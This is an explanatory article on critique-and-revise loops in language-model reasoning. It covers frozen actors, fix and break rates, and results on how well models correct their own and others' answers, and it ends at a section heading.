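# Critique and revision in language-model reasoning: when the gains come from the critic

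## What is a critique-and-revise loop, and what does freezing the actor mean?

A critique-and-revise loop uses language models to answer a question in three steps. A model called the actor gives a first answer, a critic comments on it in ordinary prose, and a reviser reads the comment and writes a new answer. The actor usually does the revising too, and often a single model fills all three roles under different prompts. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as a basic component of modern language-model systems, including agents that check their intermediate results before taking the next step.

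A second answer can be better than the first for reasons other than the critique. The model has had another attempt, it can see its earlier working, and it may have received fuller instructions. Researchers therefore often freeze the actor, meaning they leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged while they train or swap critics. This helps a good deal in judging how much of the improvement came from the critique, though it doesn't settle the question.

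### One problem, carried through the loop

Suppose the question is how many bags a bakery fills if it makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3.

The actor multiplies 4 by 12 to get 48, divides 48 by 3 and answers 16. The critic writes that the count of 48 rolls is right, but that the division wrongly includes the 30 rolls the bakery sold before packing. The reviser subtracts 30 from 48, divides the remaining 18 by 3 and answers 6, which is correct.

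With x for the question, y0 for the first answer, c for the critique and y1 for the revised answer, the loop is:

y0 = actor(x)

c = critic(x, y0)

y1 = reviser(x, y0, c)

Another round repeats the critique and revision with y1 in place of y0. Each round adds two model calls. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, prompted models through these steps and counted one call for a plain answer, three for one round of correction and five for two rounds.

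The critique in the bakery example identifies 16 as wrong and locates the mistake. Some systems explicitly require both. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the critic writes an analysis of a program, then suggestions for improving it, then a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the loop stops once the verdict is "correct". A critic's discrimination is its ability to get the verdict right. Its helpfulness is how much the text of its critique raises the chance that the reviser repairs a wrong answer.

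Feedback can also be just a number. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, call this score-based feedback and distinguish it from generative feedback, which is text. A score could rank the answer 6 above the answer 16, but it could not identify the missing subtraction.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

The prompted form of the loop goes back to two methods from 2023. In one of them, Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a single model alternates between writing feedback on its own output and using that feedback to rewrite it. The method involves no training, and the two roles differ only in their prompts. A loop like this, in which one model is both actor and critic and gets no outside information, is called self-critique. Huang and colleagues call it "intrinsic self-correction".

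*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses an actor that attempts a task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The lesson goes into a memory, which the actor receives as extra input on its next try. The memory usually holds one to three lessons, to fit within the model's input limit. The actor's weights never change, although its input grows from trial to trial. The actor starts the task afresh each time, whereas the reviser in Self-Refine edits an existing answer.

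How to interpret the results depends heavily on the evaluator. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the reference answer between trials and told the agent whether it had passed or failed. This is an oracle label, meaning a true verdict taken from the answer key. Huang and colleagues object that someone who already has the key has little reason to ask the model. Both methods came with reported gains, but Reflexion's gains on HotPotQA come from a loop with access to the key.

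### "Actor-critic" in reinforcement learning

The terms "actor" and "critic" had a different meaning in reinforcement learning before they were applied to language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, by Konda and Tsitsiklis, describes the classical arrangement, in which the critic learns a value function that estimates how well things will go from a given situation onwards. The algorithm uses that estimate to update the actor's parameters.

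Language-model training still uses critics of this kind. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the critic as a function that takes a prompt and the answer so far and returns one number, the expected reward from that point on. The critic does this at every position in the text, and training uses the numbers to update the actor. Once trained, the actor can answer without this classical critic.

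In a critique-and-revise loop, the critic writes text that the actor reads while answering. The critique changes that answer but not the actor's weights, so removing the critic from the finished system changes the revised answers.

Some methods fall between the classical scheme and the critique-and-revise loop. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), the critic writes text, but that text is used to train the actor, as in the classical scheme. In *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (2022), the language model is frozen, and a separately trained critic produces numerical estimates that steer the text as the model generates it.

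The terms are also confusing because researchers often use reinforcement learning to train the critic that writes the text. The critic is then rewarded for its outputs, as the actor is in the classical scheme. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls its critique writer the "policy network", a classical term for the actor. From here on, "critic" means the model that writes the critique, however it was trained.

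### Three arrangements called "frozen"

A frozen actor's weights stay the same, but its outputs can change, because language models usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution and because a different critique is a different input. Papers also use "frozen" or "fixed" for different arrangements, and the differences affect what one can conclude.

Some researchers treat the actor as a black box that they only prompt. Akyürek and colleagues used GPT-3, whose weights they could not change, and trained a critic less than 1/200 its size. GPT-3 wrote both the first answers and the revisions. Its revision prompt showed it how to use a critique through worked examples, each with a question, a faulty answer, a critique and the corrected answer. The researchers chose GPT-3 partly because earlier work had suggested that models below roughly 50 billion parameters could not act on a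 written critique. Xie and colleagues also treated their actor as a black box, although it was an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Because their method does not change the actor's weights, they could train the critic with one actor and pair it with another, GPT-4o, at test time.

An actor can be trained to follow critiques before it is frozen. This is done by supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs and makes those outputs more probable. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their actors on 21,973 reasoning traces and 12,000 revised answers, then kept the actors' weights fixed while they trained the critics. Such fine-tuning can raise an actor's accuracy even without a critic, so the fair baseline is the tuned actor answering by itself, which Xi and colleagues report. It also seems likely that an actor trained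 on 12,000 revised answers will follow bad critiques more readily than an untuned model would. If so, a result for one need not carry over to the other.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) keeps the actor fixed only within each round of critic training. It studies creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. In each round, the critic writes several critiques of the same first response, the actor revises the response under each critique, and a judge model scores the revisions. Training then favours the critiques that led to higher scores. After that, the actor learns from the revisions that improved on its first responses, so the next round starts with a changed actor. Critiques within a round can be compared fairly because the actor and the first response are the same. Across rounds, both models change,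 so we cannot tell from the final score alone how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Why freezing helps with attribution

The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of questions on which the final answer matches the key. For programming tasks, it is pass@1, the share of problems on which a single submitted program passes all the tests. The "1" counts submissions rather than drafts. Xie and colleagues report pass@1 for the program at the end of the loop, which after three rounds of critique is the fourth the actor has written.

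For a given question and first answer, the chance that the revision is right is

P(y1 is right) = Σ P(c | x, y0) × P(y1 is right | x, y0, c)

where the sum runs over all the critiques that the critic might write. The first factor is how likely the critic is to write a particular critique, and the second is how likely the reviser is to answer correctly after reading it. Xie and colleagues build their training objective on a sum of this form. Freezing the actor fixes the second factor, so a better critic can raise the total only by writing more of the critiques that this actor can use.

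An example with invented numbers shows why freezing the actor matters. Suppose the actor repairs a wrong answer 80% of the time after a pointed critique and 30% of the time after a vague one. Critic A writes pointed critiques a quarter of the time, which gives a repair rate of 42.5%. Critic B writes them three quarters of the time, which gives 67.5%. Because the actor is frozen, the 25-point difference comes from the critics. With a stronger actor, whose rates are 90% and 50%, critic A's repair rate would rise from 42.5% to 60% even though its critiques were the same.

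A fair comparison of two critics requires fixing more than the actor's weights. Both critics should get the same first answer, y0, to each question, because if the actor writes new answers for each critic, one critic may get mistakes that are easier to correct. The compute budget should also match, since a critic that triggers three rounds of revision uses more computation than a critic that triggers one. Each revision is partly random, so the comparison needs many questions and preferably several runs. With these controls, a difference in results can be attributed to the critiques.

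That claim is about averages over many questions. Kim and colleagues point out that a better revision on a single question does not show that the critique was useful. A capable actor may improve its answer without following the feedback, and sound feedback may fail because the actor cannot carry it out. If the critic in the bakery example had written only "check the units", the reviser might still have reworked the problem and found 6.

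### Rival explanations of a gain

Comparing two critics with the same frozen actor also doesn't show how much either critic adds over having none. If a loop raises accuracy from 60% to 66% while the actor's weights stay fixed, the six-point gain could have several sources.

The gains could come from **more attempts**. A model that gets a problem wrong once may get it right on another try, even without a critique. Majority voting, which many papers call self-consistency, uses this by having the model answer the same question several times independently and taking the most common answer. Ji and colleagues list both repeated sampling and self-correction as ways to use more computation on an answer, and Huang and colleagues insist that a loop should be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of inference compute. Comparing a loop that makes three calls with a single call mostly measures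 the benefit of the two extra calls.

**A second look** is slightly different because the reviser sees y0 as well as the question, and may notice the missing subtraction on rereading. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues ran a version of their pipeline in which the reviser gets the first answer but no critique. Akyürek and colleagues call the same step direct refinement.

The gain can also come from **a better prompt**. Huang and colleagues found that in some earlier work the feedback prompt contained more informative instructions about the task than the first prompt did. The revision then improves because the model has a better description of the task, which could have been included in the first prompt without using a loop.

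Outside information can enter the loop as an oracle label, as test results, or through a critic with access to something the actor lacks. Even knowing only that an answer is wrong helps a lot. In Huang and colleagues' oracle experiments, the loop stops as soon as an answer is correct, so revision can fix wrong answers but never spoil right ones. A critic without the answer key has to judge which answers to leave unchanged.

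The remaining possibility is **a better critique**, where the reviser fixes a real error because the critique points to it. In the bakery example, the same actor, given the same wrong answer, would be more likely to answer 6 after reading the sentence about the 30 sold rolls than after reading an irrelevant comment of equal length.

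## How does a critique raise or lower accuracy?

Revision changes accuracy in two ways: it turns some wrong answers into right ones, and it turns some right answers into wrong ones. The fix rate, g, is the share of wrong first answers that are right after revision. The break rate, b, is the share of right first answers that are wrong after revision. If a0 is the accuracy of the first answers, the accuracy after one round is

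a1 = a0(1 − b) + (1 − a0)g

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the reviser repairs.

Loops with different fix and break rates can raise accuracy by the same amount, for example from 60% to 66%. On 100 questions, the actor starts with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A loop that fixes 30% of the wrong answers and breaks 10% of the right ones makes 12 fixes and 6 breaks, which gives 66 right answers. Fixing 15% and breaking none also gives 66, as does fixing 60% and breaking 30%. The last loop changes the correctness of 42 answers for a net gain of six.

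We can therefore learn little about the two rates from before-and-after accuracies. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4's score on 200 maths word problems fell from 191 to 183 after a round of self-critique. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculated that this result is consistent with between 0 and 9 fixes and between 8 and 17 breaks. GPT-4 initially had nine wrong answers, so its fix rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%. Measuring the two rates requires recording whether each answer was right before and after revision.

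The loop gains when (1 − a0)g is larger than a0·b, or equivalently when

g / b > a0 / (1 − a0)

The ratio of fix rate to break rate needed to raise accuracy grows quickly with the actor's initial accuracy, a0. Reitich points out that the fix rate must be more than three times the break rate when the actor starts at 75%, and more than nineteen times when it starts at 95%. At 95%, even a critic that gets the actor to fix every wrong answer lowers accuracy if it spoils more than one in nineteen right answers.

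### Repeating the loop

The break-even condition can also be written as a0 < g/(g + b). If the two rates stay the same from round to round, g/(g + b) is also the level that accuracy approaches in the long run. With L for that level, the accuracy after n rounds is

a_n = L − (1 − g − b)^n × (L − a0)

When g + b is below 1, each round multiplies the remaining distance to L by 1 − g − b.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on eight models over five rounds. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted curves closely followed the measured ones. They call L an upper bound, but it is one only when accuracy starts below it. In one experiment they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B at values from 0 to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same level from above and below. Their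 revision prompt asked the question again without any written critique. Because the formula describes any second pass, a good fit is not evidence that a critique changed the accuracy.

If the loop checks each answer against an oracle label and stops at the first right one, it never turns a right answer wrong. The break rate b is then zero, and accuracy approaches a limit L of 100% over repeated rounds for any positive fix rate.

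Xie and colleagues used the same two-rate model for a simulation in which the actor starts at 10%. Their weak critic has a fix rate of 15% and a break rate of 30%, and their strong critic has 30% and 10%. Putting those settings into the equation gives these accuracies:

| Critic | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20.5% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 33.3% |
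| Strong | 10% | 36.0% | 51.6% | 61.0% | 75.0% |

The weak critic breaks right answers at twice the rate it fixes wrong ones, but it still doubles accuracy in the first round because the actor starts with nine wrong answers for every right one. If the actor started at 60% accuracy, the same critic would cut accuracy to 48% in one round, while the strong critic would raise it to 66%.

Xie and colleagues also simulate a case with no critique, in which each new draft has a 10% chance of being right, whatever came before. In the equation, g is 10% and b is 90%, so accuracy stays at 10%. Redrawing answers doesn't raise accuracy unless something chooses between the drafts, so the simulation adds a classifier that picks the final answer. Over 50,000 simulated runs, strong critiquing with a weak classifier could beat a strong classifier with no critiquing. This result depends on the rates they chose,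 and it doesn't show what rates real critics reach. The simulation also sets critiquing and classification separately, whereas in an actual loop a single critique often provides both the advice and the verdict.

### What a verdict can do without advice

Suppose the critic flags a wrong answer with probability t and a right answer with probability f. The actor keeps every answer the critic accepts. When the critic flags an answer, the actor discards it and draws a new one without reading the critique. The formula below gives the resulting rise in accuracy. It is an original derivation from the accuracy equation, not a published result.

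If all questions are equally hard for the actor, each new draw is right with probability a0. The rates are then

g = t × a0

b = f × (1 − a0)

and the accuracy equation becomes

a1 − a0 = a0(1 − a0)(t − f)

This formula depends on the critic only through t − f, which measures how well the critic distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. A critic can therefore raise accuracy even if its text contains no useful advice.

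The stronger of the two classifiers in Xie and colleagues' simulation in effect flags 80% of wrong answers (t = 0.8) and 30% of right ones (f = 0.3). On 100 questions with 60 right first answers, it flags 32 of the 40 wrong answers and 18 of the 60 right ones. The actor redraws all 50, and each new answer has a 60% chance of being right. On average, 19.2 of the 32 wrong answers become right and 7.2 of the 18 right answers become wrong, so accuracy rises to 72%. A critic that flagged answers at random would have t = f and, on average, would not change accuracy.

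The closest published measure is the "verifier gain" in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which applies to redrawing answers until a verifier accepts one. With unlimited redraws, accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 84% in the example.

Dropping the assumption of equally hard questions lowers the gain. If the actor's chance of success, p, differs between questions, the average of p(1 − p) replaces a0(1 − a0), and that average is smaller. An actor that succeeds 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half still has an accuracy of 60%, but the same critic now adds 7.5 points instead of 12. If the actor always succeeds on 60 questions and never on the other 40, redrawing adds nothing. Any gain must then come from something that changes the actor's chances, such as a critique that explains the mistake.

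Accuracy also depends on how the reviser responds to a flag. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested models on four-option questions after telling them whether their first answer was right. A model that rules out a flagged option and guesses among the other three repairs a third of its wrong answers, so a fix rate of 33% in such a test requires no understanding of the error. But an ordinary critic also flags some right answers, and this strategy loses all of them. In the example above, where redrawing the flagged answers raised accuracy by 12 points, this strategy would lower it from 60% to about 53%, because it would fix about 10.7 of the 32 flagged wrong answers and lose all 18 flagged right ones.

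With plain redrawing, a critic whose t exceeds its f cannot lower expected accuracy, however accurate the actor is, because an accurate actor usually redraws a right answer. If such a critic does lower accuracy, the reviser must be doing worse on flagged answers than a fresh attempt would, perhaps because it relies too heavily on the critic.

Xi and colleagues supplied oracle labels to measure helpfulness separately from discrimination, and all the critics they compared did better. Without the labels, some critics were too conservative, protecting right answers but repairing few wrong ones. Others were too aggressive, repairing more wrong answers but failing to protect right ones.

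Prompting alone can push a model from one tendency to the other. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B a prompt that encouraged it to find errors. Averaged over three benchmarks, its fix rate rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but its break rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. At those average rates, long-run accuracy would fall from roughly 76% to 60%, despite the higher fix rate.

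### The rates behind a measured gain

Xie and colleagues' main experiment gives enough detail to apply the equation to a trained critic. Their method, CTRL, rewards a critic when a frozen actor's revised program passes its tests. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the actor passed 7.88% of problems with its first program and 11.76% after one round with the trained critic. The paper reports 4.73% for changes from wrong to right and 0.85% for changes from right to wrong:

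7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76

The paper describes the 4.73% as a fraction of the initially incorrect programs, but the sum works only if both changes are shares of all problems. The fix rate is therefore 4.73% divided by the 92.12% of problems that the actor first got wrong, or 5.1%. The break rate is 0.85% divided by the 7.88% that it first got right, or 10.8%.

When the untrained model criticised its own programs, accuracy rose from 7.88% to 8.36%. Revision gained 2.30 points by fixing 2.5% of the incorrect programs and lost 1.82 points by breaking 23.1% of the correct ones. The trained critic led to about twice as many fixes and fewer than half as many breaks. Of its 3.40-point advantage over self-critique, 2.43 points came from more fixes and 0.97 from fewer breaks.

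The critic's verdicts alone, without its advice, may have been enough to produce this gain. This is a rough estimate based on the F1 scores that Xie and colleagues report for the verdicts. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that are wrong with the share of wrong programs that the critic flags, and there is a matching score for accepted programs. The two column labels appear to be switched, because the score under "passed" is 93%, which is implausibly high when fewer than 8% of programs pass. With the labels switched back, the scores imply t ≈ 0.90 and f ≈ 0.37 for the trained critic. The redrawing formula then predicts a gain of 3.8 points, close to the measured gain of 3.88.

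The close match is probably a coincidence. Programming problems differ widely in difficulty, so blind redrawing would gain less than the formula predicts. For self-critique, the same calculation gives t ≈ 0.81, f ≈ 0.34 and a predicted gain of 3.4 points, but the measured gain was 0.48. Still, a rise of 3.88 points is too small to show by itself that the advice was useful.

If the trained critic's first-round rates held in later rounds, accuracy would climb towards 32%. The measured figures soon fall behind that projection:

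| Rounds of critique | Projected accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.76% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 14.18% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 15.15% |
| 5 | 22.0% | 16.24% |

The shortfall comes from fewer new fixes in later rounds, not from growing damage to right answers. Compared with the first programs, the share of problems that had gone from wrong to right was 4.73% after one round, 7.27% after two and 8.12% after three, so the third round added only 0.85 points. The share that had gone from right to wrong barely changed, at 0.85%, 0.97% and 0.85%.

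The fix rate most likely falls because the first round repairs the easier failures and leaves the harder ones. Suppose the actor can repair only one in ten of its wrong programs, and succeeds on those half the time in each round. Its fix rate would be 5% in the first round, 2.6% in the second and 1.4% in the third, with no change in the critic. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of iterative program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, supports this explanation. It found that whether a model recovered from a failure depended mostly on the task. The stopping rule probably contributes too, because the actor stops revising a wrong program once the critic accepts it.

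Accuracy under self-critique cannot fall as far short of its projection. If the first-round rates held, it would reach 9.3% after five rounds and eventually level off at just under 10%. Xie and colleagues report 9.21% after five rounds.

### The same rates with a more accurate actor

At the trained critic's CodeContests rates, an actor that starts at 60% accuracy would drop to 55.6%, because revision would fix about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions and break about 6.5 correct ones. Any actor that starts above 32% would also lose accuracy at these rates.

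The rates change with the task. On MBPP+, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, the same actor starts at 77.83% accuracy. The trained critic raised this to 78.84%, with a fix rate of 11.0% and a break rate of 1.8%. A higher starting accuracy leaves fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break, so a critic can have better rates and still lower accuracy. After five rounds with GPT-4o as critic, the actor's accuracy on CodeContests rose from 7.88% to 12.48%, with an overall fix rate of 7.6% and a break rate of 30.7%. On MBPP+, GPT-4o's fix rate was higher, at 19.6%, and its break rate lower, at 9.7%, yet accuracy fell from 77.83% to 74.60%. At that break rate, GPT-4o would have needed a fix rate of about 34% to break even.

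*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) provides an even closer comparison among 29 open models that revised their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% accuracy on the maths word problems of GSM8K, and Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on the yes-or-no reading questions of BoolQ. Both fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its right answers and still gained 25.5 points, while the larger one broke only 5.4% and lost 1.1 points.

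That 17% is suspiciously low, since Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the slightly older Llama3-8B on GSM8K. Zhang's scoring counts an answer in an unreadable format as wrong, so some of the 25.5-point gain may come from second answers that were easier to read. The 2024 measurements by Yang, Zhang and colleagues show the same effect with higher starting accuracy. Llama3-8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1% on GSM8K, although it changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. If it had corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at Llama's rates, it would have fallen by almost five points.

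An accurate actor may also have a lower fix rate, because the errors it still makes are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes this as the "error depth hypothesis". Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of those of DeepSeek, the stronger model. More of DeepSeek's errors were in how it set up or reasoned about the problem. Over three rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 68%, while DeepSeek's stopped improving after the first round, at 20%. Results from two models are weak evidence for a general rule, but they give good reason not to assume that a fix rate measured on a weak actor will hold for a strong one.

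A forecast of accuracy can become less reliable when the mix of questions changes, even if the models stay the same. Reitich estimated fix and break rates on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels, in a set-up where one model solved each problem again after seeing another model's worked solution. Predictions from these rates were off by an average of 0.8 points on new problems with the same mix of levels, but by 7.1 points when the test contained only one level. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced the latter error to 3.8 points.

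## Does a model improve its answers by criticising them itself?

Self-critique attracted much interest in 2023 because it needs no second model, training or answer key. The results for Self-Refine already differed sharply between tasks, as the figures reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) show. Self-critique raised GPT-4's preference score from 3.8 to 36.2 on sentiment reversal, which means rewriting praise as complaint or the reverse. On maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%.

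Other reports on reasoning were more encouraging. RCI, another method from 2023, reportedly raised scores by about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues picked benchmarks where earlier work had found such gains, then ran the loop with and without the answer key.

### With and without the answer key

Both versions ran for at most two rounds. GPT-3.5 worked through the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets and GPT-4 through 200 questions from each. The figures are percentages of right answers:

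| Model and benchmark | First answer | With labels | Without labels, round 1 | Without labels, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Labels that show which answers are correct produce a gain by themselves, because they keep the model from revising those that are already right. On GSM8K, GPT-4 revised only its nine wrong answers and corrected four of them.

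A rough calculation suggests that such a gain on CommonSenseQA requires little skill. Each question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had ignored its critiques and picked at random from the options it hadn't yet tried each time the loop continued, two rounds would have repaired half of its errors. Accuracy would have risen from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that the loop reached. For GPT-4, the same guessing would give 91.0%. Its measured accuracy was only 85.5%, presumably because it often repeated the wrong option it had first chosen.

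The wording of the review prompt probably contributed to GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA without labels. Following the earlier work, Huang and colleagues told the model to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. They therefore tried three less leading wordings on two other models. Llama-2's GSM8K accuracy still fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0% after one round. GPT-4 Turbo did better, falling only from 91.5% to 91.0% with the best wording, a loss of one question in 200.

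So the evidence of harm is strong for the weaker models. For GPT-4 Turbo it is safer to conclude only that self-critique didn't help.

### An incomplete first prompt

Self-Refine reported one of its successes on CommonGen-Hard, a task where the model has to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The score is the share of those concepts that appear in the text. Self-Refine raised it from 44.0 to 67.0, using seven model calls.

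Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not clearly require the model to use every concept, while the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. When they reran the original prompts on a version of GPT-3.5, self-critique raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. They then added a sentence to the first prompt requiring all the concepts. With that change, a single call scored 81.8, and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1.

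It is easy to leave a first prompt incomplete by accident, and the same problem returns in some of the newer experiments below.

### Tests on newer models

Results since 2023 are more mixed than Huang and colleagues' title suggests, though gains on difficult questions are usually small. Zhang tested 82 combinations of model and benchmark, and a round of self-critique lowered accuracy in 39. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, where models judge whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

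On BoolQ, Devstral-2's score fell from 91.4% to 30.5% after revision, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. Uncertainty alone would not lower the score that far, so the revision prompt must have made the model systematically reverse its answers or write them in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

Zhang also gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ. Some prompts urged the model to keep its answer, and others urged it to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral prompt. The prompts that pushed hardest for a change added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

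Most of these benchmarks have short answers, but *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 harder problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law essays and humanities questions. A judge model marks each response against a checklist of about ten items, and the response passes only if it meets them all. The model being tested can revise up to four times, with no feedback, and decides when to stop.

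When 34 models criticised and revised their own answers, their pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 20.8%. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. All four still failed most of the time, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain these results.

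Lee and colleagues argue that the models can fix their answers but can't tell what needs fixing. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist, without saying which items it had failed, its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 75.8%. The argument is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the size of the gain suggests. Most of the checklists were built from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution as well as point to a gap.

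### Models that already revise while they think

Many current models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (the working before the final answer) and often check and change it along the way. Their first answer may therefore already have been revised. This raises two questions: how much this internal revision improves the answer, and whether prompting the model to criticise and revise it again improves it further.

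In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to find each point in the chain of thought where the solver reached a candidate answer, and treated everything after the first candidate as reflection. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

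Reflection raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, but used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where extra checking would presumably have been more useful.

These figures exclude corrections that a model makes before it reaches its first answer, because Kang and colleagues count those as part of the first attempt. Their result is about reconsidering a finished answer, which is also what a critique-and-revise loop has the model do.

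Prompting a model for another round of self-revision seems to add little. In the RefineBench tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn, and its pass rate fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. It mostly checked that the existing answer was coherent and seldom tried a new approach. Reasoning models still did somewhat better than others. In the closest comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-30B, the one trained to reason at length gained 1.4 points over successive revisions, while the ordinary one lost 1.6.

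Zhang's results include some larger gains for reasoning models. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) rose from 79.5% to 86.1% on GSM8K. But there may be a simpler explanation than self-critique. Zhang found that a different reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, hit a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts. If the distilled model also hit the limit often, the second round gave it a chance to finish its reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus itself corrected 27 wrong answers in its second round and changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones.

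Longer thinking doesn't reliably make a model better at revising, even when feedback identifies its errors. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use with detailed outside feedback, thinking mode raised the correction rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but lowered those of some other models.

### Its own errors and other people's

A model may fail to correct an answer because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't apply the knowledge to its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these two causes by varying where an error appears. The same error, such as "the answer of 1 + 1 is 3", is placed either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues.

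The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in corrections between the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average by 89.3%, so these models could often make the correction but didn't start to on their own.

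Tsui attributes this blind spot to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while in two datasets written by reasoning models the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models show little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a blind spot of 68.9% on altered GSM8K solutions, but after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning it did slightly better on errors in its own reply than on those in the user's message. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) addresses the remaining theoretical question of why producing a word should make an error in it harder to detect.

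The 64.5% does not measure the share of errors that self-critique misses. Tsui inserted most of the errors into the replies, and the two conditions differ in where the error appears as well as in who seems to have written it, since the model continues a reply in one and starts a new reply in the other. In a critique-and-revise loop, the model normally starts a new reply too and is explicitly told to check the answer, so the loop is closer to the condition in which models do well.

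Tsui's test on natural errors is more relevant to the loop. When models saw mistakes they had really made and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Some errors therefore go uncorrected only because they appear in the model's own answer. But the models still missed most of the errors, so presenting an answer as someone else's would be a limited remedy.

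Those remaining errors fit an older worry about self-critique, which *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls circularity. The critic shares the actor's blind spots, and rereading an answer can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. Such a critic would approve a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

Bias towards one's own output is a separate claim. Establishing it requires showing that a critic judges its own answers more leniently than equally good answers from elsewhere. Tsui's main experiment comes close, but the models did not write the inserted errors themselves, so it measures the effect of the speaker's role more than any preference for a familiar style. The RefineBench results are also suggestive, because most models stopped revising after three or four turns with more than two thirds of their responses still failing. This shows overconfidence, but it is unknown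 whether the models would have been stricter with another model's work.

### When checking is easier than solving

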